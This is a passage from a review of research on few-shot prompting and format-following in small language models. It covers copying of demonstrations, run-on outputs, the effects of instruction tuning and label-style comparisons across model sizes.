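| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Instruction-tuned | 7.34% | 89.38% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Instruction-tuned | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | Base | 0% | 0% |
| StarCoder2 3B | Base | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Code 3B | Base | 0% | 0.58% |

The smallest model improved greatly, while the other four hardly changed. Valid JSON was only part of the task, and Kavathekar and colleagues found that even DeepSeek-Coder, given three demonstrations, answered entirely correctly about 47% of the time.

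The zeros probably overstate how badly the other models failed. Kavathekar and colleagues read 200 zero-shot responses from the failing models and found that some gave the correct answer and then started a new, unrelated query. A stop sequence might have prevented some of these run-ons, but it would not have fixed the outputs with faulty JSON. The researchers saw no pattern regular enough for automatic processing and did not pursue it.

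The software may also have affected the result for DeepSeek-Coder. On a phone chip, a compressed version of the model produced valid JSON for 40 of 100 requests without demonstrations and for 60 with three. Compression should not make a model better at following a format, so the higher rate without demonstrations, 40% compared with 7.34%, suggests that the two setups differed in some other way, such as the chat template or when generation stopped. Demonstrations helped in both setups, but they raised the rate by only 20 points on the phone chip, compared with 82 points in the other setup.

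### Up to 160 demonstrations

Min and colleagues found little benefit beyond eight demonstrations. Tang and colleagues tested up to 160 on seven instruction-tuned models, which classified software requirements (sentences describing what a program must do). In the simpler task, the models decided whether a requirement was functional (what the program does) or non-functional (such as how fast or secure it is). For the main comparison, the researchers chose the demonstrations whose wording was most similar to the requirement being classified.

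The four small models behaved quite differently on this task:

- Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start as demonstrations increased.
- Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B improved until they had about 5 to 20 demonstrations, then slowly declined.
- Mistral 7B kept improving.

With more than 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.2 3B either labelled every requirement functional or seemed to guess. Even at its best setting, it recognised 98% of functional requirements but only 24% of non-functional ones. This is not necessarily a format failure, since "functional" is an allowed answer. When the task had more categories, the model often assigned several to the same requirement, which is a clearer format failure. Its performance on that task fell sharply beyond 80 demonstrations.

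Tang and colleagues call the decline over-prompting and attribute it to a limited ability to understand long texts. The prompts certainly fitted in the context window, since Llama 3.2 3B accepts 128,000 tokens and one of the two collections of requirements contains only about 12,000 words in total. Their explanation remains possible, because a model can make poor use of a text that fits. However, Mistral 7B, the one small model that kept improving, has the shortest window of the four, at 32,000 tokens.

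The evidence on Mistral may be unreliable. In the paper's final table for the task with more categories, Mistral and GPT-3.5 have identical precision and recall for nine of the ten non-functional categories. This looks like a copying error, and it is unclear whether it affects other results.

### When no examples score higher

Demonstrations for maths problems often contain a worked solution as well as the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such solutions still help newer models. They used instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters because base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction. They tested the models on GSM8K and the harder MATH collection.

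At first, models scored higher on GSM8K with eight demonstrations than with none. The prompt told the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box, but the parser took the last number in the output, which did not always match the boxed answer. Demonstrations ending in "So the answer is" led the models to write answers that the parser could read. When Cheng and colleagues changed the parser to look in the box, the score without demonstrations rose above all the others.

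To see which part of a demonstration mattered, researchers replaced more and more of it with "xxx". Accuracy under the original parser fell as they removed the question and then the solution. Keeping only the closing phrase with the answer still helped, but removing that too returned accuracy to about its level without demonstrations. Most of the apparent gain in reasoning therefore came from the model ending its responses in a form the parser could read.

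The first comparison applied the new parser only to the prompts without demonstrations, which gave those prompts an advantage. A later comparison used corrected scoring for all prompts, and eight demonstrations still rarely helped the newer models. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without demonstrations. But Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, improved considerably with them. Since the scoring no longer depended on how a response ended, the worked solutions probably helped these weaker models to reason.

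Many individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays nearly the same. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong in both cases. The demonstrations therefore changed whether the model was right on 183 problems, which an evaluator who compared only the two accuracy scores would miss.

### When examples help and when they harm

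A few demonstrations help most when a small model can do the task but does not yet produce the requested format. The number-format study and DeepSeek-Coder's jump in valid JSON both show this. Demonstrations seem especially useful when the format is hard to describe in words. Very weak models can also gain from worked solutions.

Extra demonstrations are less likely to help with the format, because the first few already show it. They may still help a model tell the categories apart, as they apparently did for Mistral 7B. Even 20 demonstrations can be too many for a model of about 3 billion parameters, though the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

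Demonstrations can also make a model less likely to follow a format it already follows without them. In the gene study by Wysocka and colleagues, all three general instruction-tuned models followed the format less often with four demonstrations than with none. This is stronger evidence that demonstrations can harm format-following than most of the declines in F1 or accuracy, which could equally come from wrong labels or a faulty parser.

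Therefore, no single number of demonstrations is safe for all small models. The largest improvements came with the first one to three, so evaluators would probably see most of the effect on format by comparing zero, one and three demonstrations on the same questions, if they measure parse-failure rates as well as accuracy.

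## Why do small models copy the examples, run past the answer or fall back on familiar formats?

Counting outputs can show how often a model fails to follow a format. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the model, the prompt or the training data and check whether the failure changes too. They have done this most thoroughly for copying. There is some evidence of this kind for running past the answer and less for falling back on familiar formats, where much of the explanation is still conjecture.

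### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head weights the earlier positions and passes on information from those with the highest weights. Some heads, called induction heads, learn during training to continue repeated sequences. If the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next.

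After the last "Category:" in the news prompt, such a head would raise the probability of "Sports" and "Business", which followed the same word in the demonstrations. This would help the model reply with only a label, but it would also favour two wrong answers over "World". The same mechanism could explain both why demonstrations help models follow a format and why models copy the answers in them.

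*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tested these heads by switching them off. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from them. The paper calls its evidence only suggestive for small models that, like ordinary transformers, also have layers that process each position separately. It has no such tests for large models.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) disabled 1–3% of the induction heads in two models. With ten demonstrations, accuracy on simple word-sequence tasks fell by up to 18.3%, while disabling random heads reduced it much less.

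However, induction heads may not be the most important heads for few-shot prompts. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot scores on 19 tasks more than disabling induction heads did, in all three models tested. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the demonstrations show. A copied answer therefore doesn't prove that induction heads produced it.

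### Copying an example or applying a rule

When a model gives the right answer to an ordinary few-shot prompt, it is hard to tell whether it worked the answer out or copied a similar example. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a prompt in which the two lead to different answers. This is a shortened version with the lines rearranged:

```
big trum = trum-or
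small dap = dap-il
many pab = pab-nak
one fen = fen-um
big one zud = zud-or-um
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big many wug =
```

The ending for "big" is "-or" and the ending for "many" is "-nak", so the correct answer is "wug-or-nak". No line shows "big" and "many" together, so the model has to combine endings from separate lines. A model that copies the endings from the closest example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". The full prompts contained 14 solved lines, with new words and endings each time.

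The main measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = P(copied answer) / [P(copied answer) + P(correct answer)]

If the copied answer has a probability of 0.03 and the correct one has 0.01, P(copy) is 0.75. Six of the 17 models copied, with a P(copy) of at least 0.70. Eight combined the endings, with a P(copy) of at most 0.30, and the other three fell in between. The table shows how often ten of the models wrote each kind of answer.

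| Model | P(copy) | Wrote correct answer | Wrote copied answer | Wrote only one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 1% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 0% | 7% | 75% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.73 | 5% | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 6% | 5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.49 | 4% | 3% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 43% | 1% | 52% |
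| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 54% | 2% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 93% | 0% | 4% |

Size alone does not determine whether a model copies. Pythia 12B, a base model, tends to copy where Qwen3 1.7B tends to answer correctly, despite having about seven times as many parameters. All five Pythia models copied, and copying did not steadily decrease as they got larger. Size did seem to help within the Qwen2.5 family, where P(copy) fell from 0.86 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 7 billion.

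The amount of training text alone also does not determine whether a model copies. Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a P(copy) of 0.06 after about a trillion tokens. OLMoE, which also has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, still assigned the copied answer the higher probability after 5 trillion.

As is usual with likelihood scoring, P(copy) ignores every answer except the two it compares. In practice, many models mostly wrote the made-up word with a single ending, such as "wug-or". Qwen3 0.6B did this 86% of the time. Eight of the 14 solved lines in the full prompt have only one ending, so these models may have been following the most common layout. That would also be copying, but P(copy) can't detect it.

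### Blocking attention

To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention to chosen words from the position where the model answers. The words stayed in the prompt, but the model could not read them directly when it chose its answer. The effect appears in the margin

*m* = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(copied answer),

which is positive when the model prefers the correct answer.

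For Pythia 2.8B, *m* was −2.1, so the copied answer was about eight times as probable as the correct one. Blocking the "-um" in the closest example raised *m* to +2.6, which made the correct answer about 13 times as probable. For Qwen3 8B, the word "many" in the question mattered more. Blocking it lowered *m* from +8.9 to −1.5, and the model switched to the copied answer. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect in either group.

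This is strong evidence about cause, and more direct than comparing hidden states against a random-text control. In the models that copied, the ending in the closest example influenced the margin about twice as much as the word in the question did. In the models that combined endings, the word in the question influenced it several times as much as the example did.

But stopping a model from copying does not make it able to work out the right answer. Yang and colleagues identified ten attention heads in SmolLM2 360M that favoured the copied answer, and trained the model with a penalty that almost eliminated those heads' attention to the closest ending. The model still never wrote the correct form.

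They also disabled the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia 2.8B by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. The model's success rate rose from 5% to 11% on the missing combination, but fell from 81% to 56% on combinations that the prompt did show. Induction heads therefore contribute to copying, but they also support legitimate uses of the prompt. At least on this task, models seem to fall back on copying when they can't construct the answer.

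### How the ability develops in training

OLMo-2 7B has many public checkpoints, which are versions saved during pre-training. Yang and colleagues used them to estimate when the model first became able to do each part of the task.

| Change in OLMo-2 7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new made-up word | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the first feature | 76 billion |
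| Writes at least half of the combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the second feature | 338 billion |
| The question influences the margin more than the closest ending | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the correct answer first among four more often than chance | About 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination in at least 15% of cases | About 3.6 trillion |

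For roughly a trillion tokens of training, the model's answers depended more on the question than on the closest example but were still mostly wrong. A wrong answer from a small model is therefore weak evidence that the question had no effect.

Most other models that learned the task developed in a similar order, but in an older 7-billion-parameter OLMo, control switched back and forth, and accuracy rose before the switch became permanent. In ten of the 17 training runs, accuracy never rose above chance. The order was also less clear in a version of the task that used short codes instead of word endings.

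Copying also depends on the prompt. OLMo 3 7B had a P(copy) of 0.05 on the made-up words, but *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that it strongly tended to repeat an answer when every demonstration shared it. The demonstrations in the made-up-word prompts have different endings, so they provide less evidence that any one ending will recur.

### Copied labels and pruned neurons

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found copying in ordinary sentiment classification. The paper tested two base models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), on prompts in which one demonstration was identical to the test review. When that demonstration had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated it 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%.

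Random labels had little effect in the study by Min and colleagues because randomly chosen demonstrations rarely resemble the test case. Wrong labels did much more harm when Lyu and colleagues chose the most similar demonstrations for each review. An evaluator who selects demonstrations by similarity therefore needs to check their labels more carefully.

The 74–82% figures probably overstate how often a model would write a copied label. The scoring compared how probable the review was after each label, so an exact copy of the review after the wrong label directly favoured that label. Expecting the same text to have the same label twice is also reasonable.

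Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, tried to remove the tendency to copy from the model itself. They defined a copying error as a wrong answer that matches the answer in one of the demonstrations. For example, if a prompt shows that "lamp" has one vowel and "river" has two, then asks about "banana", the answer "2" is a copying error. Copying errors made up most of the errors by GPT-2 Small, BLOOM 560M and OPT 1.3B on three simple word tasks.

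Ali and colleagues used vowel counting to find neurons that made copied answers more probable, then pruned those neurons by setting their weights to zero. This also improved accuracy on other tasks. With one demonstration, OPT 350M's accuracy at converting letters to upper case rose from 24% to 51%, while pruning the same number of random neurons gave 23%. With four demonstrations, accuracy rose only from 92% to 97%, since the unpruned model made few errors.

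The random-pruning control makes it likely that these neurons contribute to the errors. But the definition of a copying error is less useful for classification. If the demonstrations cover all four news categories, every wrong category counts as copied, even if the model misunderstood the article and ignored the demonstrations.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

A model can also copy text that the prompt explicitly marks as a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* tested six instruction-tuned models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on software tool calls. The prompts were agent transcripts of the model's apparent earlier actions, not demonstrations of solved tasks.

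The researcher measured the probability of a faulty call before the attempt and again once the transcript contained the call and its error message. Among four possible calls, including the correct one, the faulty call's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. It rose in every model, from 0.14 to 0.88 in SmolLM2 135M and from 0.01 to 0.25 in Llama 3.2 1B.

The researcher replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of the call's wording from the effect of reporting that it had failed. The faulty call still became much more probable, and its wording accounted for 83% of the total effect. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability. Most of the effect disappeared when the transcript included a note that an attempt had failed but omitted the call itself.

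In a control, recording a different failed call removed most of the effect, but not all. The two calls shared many words, so some copying was still possible.

Higher probability did not always change the output. With greedy decoding, SmolLM2 135M repeated the faulty call word for word in 43% of cases, but Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B never did. The average rate was 19%, up from zero before the failure.

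Models can also repeat themselves without copying. In a test where Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own actions on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the software deleted each failed attempt from the transcript, the rate rose to 80%. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, so when deleting a failure restored the earlier prompt, the model made the same call again.

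These results suggest that a few-shot prompt should not include an example of a bad answer, even one labelled as wrong. This is an extrapolation, because a user's example differs from a record of the model's own actions.

### Why the text continues after the answer

A base model learns to predict documents, and a few-shot prompt looks like part of a document that lists examples. If such lists in the training data average 20 entries and the model can't tell how long the current one is, the chance that the list ends after any particular entry is about one in 20. Another entry is then a better prediction than the end of the document.

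Induction heads would also make run-ons more likely. In the news prompt, each label is followed by a blank line and the word "Article:". Once the model has written "World" and a blank line, "Article:" continues the pattern. Each invented example then makes the pattern longer. This explanation fits the run-ons evaluators see, although the experiments on induction heads did not test it directly.

Evaluators even rely on this behaviour. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (2023) put blank lines between the parts of its 1-shot prompts and cut each output off at the first blank line, which only works if the model reproduces the blank line after its answer.

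Base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction, don't always produce long outputs. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The tuned versions generally wrote longer outputs across the four tasks tested. When asked for a story, apparently without demonstrations, the base versions often added a short continuation to the request instead of writing one. The repeated layout of a few-shot prompt probably also encourages long outputs, because it gives the model an obvious next thing to write.

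Code models also run past the answer, since a source file usually contains more than one function. *Babbling Suppression* (2026) tested ten models on writing single functions in Python and Java. Correct solutions typically ended within 100 to 200 tokens, but most of the models then added explanations, tests or alternative versions.

*When to Stop?* (2024) found extra functions, test code and endlessly repeated comments in the outputs of every code model it examined. It attributes this extra material to training data in which similar material follows a function. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models on data with and without such material, rather than only describing outputs.

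### How tuning teaches a model to stop

In instruction tuning, each response in the training data normally ends with a special token that closes the assistant's turn. The model learns to predict this token, so it becomes probable once a response is complete. In pre-training data, an end token appears only where a whole document ends.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, measured how much such training helps on a coding task. The model sees the code before and after a gap, but no demonstrations, and has to write the missing part. An answer counts only if it matches the original code exactly, apart from spacing. The researchers tuned two models on about 100,000 examples, all of which stopped where the gap ended.

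Every output was scored twice, first as written and then after being cut to the number of lines in the correct answer. The table shows the results on 1,950 gaps.

| Model | Tuned on gap-filling examples? | As written | Cut to the right number of lines | Gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | No | 45.7% | 52.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Yes | 58.5% | 59.2% | 0.7 points |
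| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | No | 42.8% | 48.8% | 6.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Yes | 61.4% | 61.8% | 0.4 points |

Before tuning, about 6% of the outputs were correct except for extra lines at the end, and after tuning almost none were. The models also got better at filling the gaps. Their scores rose by 7 to 13 points even when the software cut the outputs both before and after tuning. Stopping at the right place therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement.

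The paper calls the original models "base", but they appear to be the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. If so, training them to end chat replies did not fully teach them to end code. A chat model that can stop after a paragraph might likewise not stop after a one-word label.

A second training method, direct preference optimization, rewarded the models for preferring the correct completion in each pair. After this training, cutting the outputs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a short Python test from 8.7% to 21.3%. After ordinary tuning on the correct completions, cutting raised it only from 44.9% to 47.2%. The wrong completion in each pair typically differed from the correct one in a single name and ended in the same place. Comparing the two would teach the model little about where to stop, which may explain why cutting helped more after preference optimization.

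Tuned models still sometimes fail to stop. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 received an unintelligible string. Within a few hundred tokens, the model wrote that it should ask for clarification, but it then analysed the string for more than 19,000 further tokens, until it reached the limit. In another case, a Qwen3.5 model repeated its final answer over and over. The paper looks for extreme behaviour, so these cases do not show how common the problem is.

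### Formats learned in tuning

Instruction tuning also teaches a model what replies usually look like. If the training responses mostly contain full sentences, explanations and code fences, the model is likely to produce these as soon as the assistant's turn begins. The demonstrations then have to make a bare label more probable than the model's usual opening. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly separates ordinary text, which supplies most of a model's knowledge, from instruction data, which shapes how the model expresses it. The paper presents this as a framework for choosing training data, so it isn't evidence for the explanation here.

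The gene study by Wysocka and colleagues offers some evidence that instruction tuning can make a model less likely to use the requested format. With four demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B used that format far less often than its base version, but the two versions of Gemma 7B were almost equal. The difference between Llama and Gemma probably comes from the data or methods used to tune each model.

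*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a smaller effect when models complete sequences from artificial languages. In the version of the test with commas, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.1% as a base model and 56.3% after instruction tuning. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and about half as large for Mistral NeMo 12B. Without commas, tuning made no difference for Llama or Qwen. Instruction tuning may therefore slightly weaken a model's ability to continue an unfamiliar pattern in some layouts.

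Erfanian and colleagues ran a more controlled test, changing only the type of training example. They tuned copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 32,000 examples each. They tuned one copy only on import statements, which are short lines that load other code, and another only on gaps where the model might invent a method name.

On a test with gaps several lines long, the original model got 16.1% right, the copy tuned on method names got 24.6%, and the copy tuned on import statements got 0.8%. Erfanian and colleagues conclude that the model tuned on imports had learned to write something short that resembled an import, even where the gap needed a longer block of code. The result shows that narrow tuning can create a strong habit. Because the prompts had no demonstrations, it doesn't show how many would be needed to overcome that habit.

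Supplying the start of the reply is another way to test for a habit. In a zero-shot experiment by Cappelletti and colleagues, doing this with Llama 3.1 8B put a valid option letter first on almost every question, so the model's usual opening had been preventing the letter from coming first.

### Turn markers and numerical precision

A chat template that differs from the one used in tuning could cause all three failures. If the software omits the turn markers, an instruction-tuned model receives plain text, much as it did in pre-training, and may go back to continuing the list of examples. If the software uses another model's markers, the model may treat them as ordinary text and repeat them. If the software does not recognise the token that ends a turn, it may keep generating text after the model has ended its turn.

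These predictions follow from how the models are trained, and Hugging Face's warning about mismatched markers is consistent with them. To confirm them for a particular model, an evaluator would have to change only the markers and keep the words and the stopping rule the same. Few comparisons isolate the markers this way. For example, the template might explain why DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B performed so differently in the two function-calling setups, but those setups also differed in hardware and compression.

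The placement of the demonstrations may also matter. Some developers put them in separate chat turns as a remedy. Camassa and Shiller's results with larger models show how strongly a model can follow what appear to be its own earlier replies.

Numerical precision is another possible cause. People who run small models on their own machines often use quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes the token probabilities, which is enough to alter the output when two tokens are nearly tied. If a label and the first word of an explanation are almost equally likely, rounding could determine whether the model responds with the label or the explanation.

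Yang and colleagues report a related effect, although they compared 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic and did not test quantization. For the Pythia models, 16-bit arithmetic exaggerated the effect of blocking the closest ending by 13–62%. They also ran Pythia 1.4B on 50 prompts, both singly and in batches padded to equal length. Switching between the two made almost no difference in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it could change the probability of an answer by a factor of about 13.

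None of this moved a model out of the copying group, so rounding does not explain the overall pattern, but it could explain why the same prompt gives a different answer on another computer.

### Does tuning harm small models?

One early result suggested that small models might not benefit from instruction tuning. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned models of five sizes on about 40 tasks and tested them without demonstrations on kinds of task absent from the tuning data. Tuning improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion.

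Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, leaving little for new tasks, but they did not test this explanation.

Small models have since become much better at following instructions. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 0.6B almost always put its answer after the requested words, except on very hard maths problems. But many things have changed since 2021, including the amount and quality of training data, so this improvement alone does not show what went wrong in the earlier experiment.

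In a more direct comparison, Yang and colleagues tuned SmolLM2 1.7B on short exercises that defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that the model could answer only from the definition. As a control, they tuned another copy on the original documents the exercises were based on. They then gave both copies few-shot classification prompts with made-up symbols as labels, so the models had to work out what each label meant from the prompt.

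Compared with the control, the exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points on TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, and by 17.2 points on DBpedia, where it classifies encyclopedia entries by category. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on a third test, which uses questions from Yahoo. None of these datasets appeared in the exercises. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 also improved on two of the three datasets.

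So tuning can help a small model on unseen data. But the new datasets required the same skill as the exercises, whereas Wei and colleagues tested different kinds of task. On tests that needed other skills, the results were mixed. SmolLM2 lost a few points in relational reasoning, and its tendency to copy in the made-up-word test did not change.

The code-infilling experiment by Erfanian and colleagues also suggests that model size still matters. Training on their full set of examples, which were mostly short completions, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on gaps several lines long from 16.1% to 22.9% but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 27.1% to 11.0%. They think the smaller model had too little capacity to learn the short completions without forgetting how to write longer ones. This resembles the explanation from 2021, but a comparison of two models on one small test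 cannot show whether it is right.

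## Do larger models follow the same prompts better?

Larger models usually follow a format better than smaller ones in the same family, but size predicts this poorly across families, and a model with 1 billion parameters sometimes does better than one with 70 billion. The gap also depends on the format requested. In one test with three demonstrations, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered with an allowed letter 0.6% of the time and the largest 98% of the time, but the two were almost equal when the options were numbered instead of lettered.

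### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of model sizes should change as little as possible besides size, so the instruction, the demonstrations and their order should be identical. Baseline scores in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) show the problem with varying the prompt. The models solved puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, scored 4.1% on exact answers and Qwen2.5 7B scored 2.6%, but these two scores are no evidence about size because Tiny Aya had a much more detailed prompt.

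The turn markers are an exception, because each instruction-tuned model needs its own.

The parser and the comparison rule should also be the same, although this does not guarantee fairness. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen3 32B fell many more places in the ranking than most small models did under one set of rules. The token limit should leave enough room for the wordiest model. Numerical precision should match too, since people often compress a large model to fit it into memory and run a small one uncompressed.

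Even then, models with the same family name can differ in training. The Llama models in the next test come from three releases: 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), and 3.3 (another 70 billion model). The Qwen2.5 models all come from one release, so they allow a cleaner comparison of sizes.

### One question with three kinds of label

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave the same multiple-choice questions to 20 instruction-tuned open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They labelled the options with letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals, and told the models to reply with only the label. They tested each model with no demonstrations and with three. An output counted only if it matched a label exactly.

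The table shows label fidelity, which counts any allowed label, even if the answer is wrong. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The fourth column also counts answers that give an ordinary number instead of a letter.

| Model | Letters, 0 demonstrations | Letters, 3 demonstrations | Letters or numbers accepted, 3 demonstrations | Roman numerals, 3 demonstrations |
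|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6% | 0.6% | 93% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14% | 14% | 89% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7% | 10% | 73% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 74% | 93% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97% | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 86% | 93% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 79% | 91% | 66% |
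| Med42 8B (a medical Llama) | 69% | 74% | 84% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 68% | 81% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 25% | 25% | 62% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 34% | 56% | 78% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 69% | 66% | 95% | 58% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 100% | 94% | 97% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

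In the Qwen family, larger models used letters far more reliably, with most of the improvement coming between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the Llama family, both 70-billion-parameter models used letters less reliably than the 1-billion-parameter model. But both did better than the small model with Roman numerals, so their weaker results with letters don't mean that larger Llamas are generally worse at following a format.

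With numbered options, the differences almost vanished and size hardly mattered. Given three demonstrations, 19 of the 20 models produced an allowed number at least 98.5% of the time, and Phi-3 14B did so 92% of the time.

### Numbers in place of letters

In most of its failures, the smallest Qwen model answered with a bare number, such as "3", when the options ran from A to J. Its outputs were short, as the instruction required, but it kept writing numbers even when the prompt included three demonstrations with letter answers.

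Labeling answer options with the wrong symbols can hide a model's ability. On the easier MMLU, with four options and no demonstrations, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 5% with letters and 38% with numbers, while Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 18% and 57%. Both models beat the 25% expected from guessing when the labels were numbers, so they knew some of the answers, but they lost most of the credit when the labels were letters.

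The cause of this behavior is unclear. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Lim and Lim partly blame biases from training, including the way models split text into tokens. They print no outputs, so readers cannot check whether "3" meant the third option or the answer itself, since some MMLU-Pro questions have numerical answers. An evaluator could test this by replacing each number with the letter of the option in that position and scoring the outputs again.

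Lim and Lim also compared five of the tuned models with their base versions. With letter labels and three demonstrations, tuning raised accuracy by 27 points for Qwen2.5 14B and 14 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 2 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.2 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Mistral 7B lost about 1 point. Tuning improved average accuracy across the label styles in nine of ten comparisons, but it narrowed the gap between the styles in only five.

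They conclude that the preference for numbers starts in pre-training. This is plausible, since the base version of Qwen2.5 0.5B also scored close to zero with letters. But the comparison used accuracy, and under exact matching, a response that gave the right letter and then kept going would also score zero.

### The same instruction can help one model and hurt another

Averaged over all 20 models, three demonstrations raised label fidelity with letters from 51% to 58%. Llama 3.1 8B went from 15% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B from 16% to 71%, while Qwen2.5 14B fell from 97% to 80%. Lim and Lim found no statistically significant improvement, meaning that the models did not tend to move in the same direction. Their description of few-shot prompting as ineffective here is too strong, because it had a very large effect on some models.

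Even for one model, the effect of demonstrations depended on how the options were labeled. With three demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 27 points when the options were labeled with letters and fell by 14 points when they were labeled with numbers.

Removing the instruction to pick an option and reply with only the letter had similarly mixed effects on MMLU without demonstrations. When the options had letters, Qwen2.5 0.5B improved from 5% to 15% and Qwen2.5 1.5B from 18% to 32%, but the larger Qwen2.5 7B fell from 70% to 38% and OLMo 2 32B from 71% to 35%. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B barely changed.

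In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. A model choosing labels at random would score about 25% on MMLU. With letters as labels, Llama 3.2 1B scored 25% and Qwen2.5 14B scored 17%. Qwen's lower score does not clearly indicate worse behaviour, because pointing out that the options are blank would be a sensible reply.

### How far to trust the figures

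Neither version of the paper mentions chat templates, and the printed prompts are plain text. If the tuned models received no turn markers, this may have hurt performance more in some model families than in others. That could explain why Llama 3.1 8B and both 70-billion-parameter Llamas did so badly without demonstrations and so much better with them. The paper also gives no token limit or stop sequence. In the printed example, the prompt with demonstrations ends after the last option, while the one without them ends in "Answer:", though this may just be an omission in the illustration.

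All the models had 4-bit weights. That is consistent, but compression may do more damage to small models than to large ones.

Lim and Lim tested the three largest models on only 5% of the questions, or about 600 from MMLU-Pro. A score near 70% is therefore uncertain by about 4 points either way. That is too little to explain why the large Llamas scored 9 to 12 points below Llama 3.2 1B on letters, or almost 30 points below Qwen2.5 72B.

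Exact matching is a bigger concern because it would count an output such as "B." or "B. Kidney" as a failure, although most parsers could handle it. In the letter test, 18–19% of the large Llamas' outputs failed even when the scoring also accepted numbers. Without the raw text, there is no way to tell how many of these had only an extra full stop.

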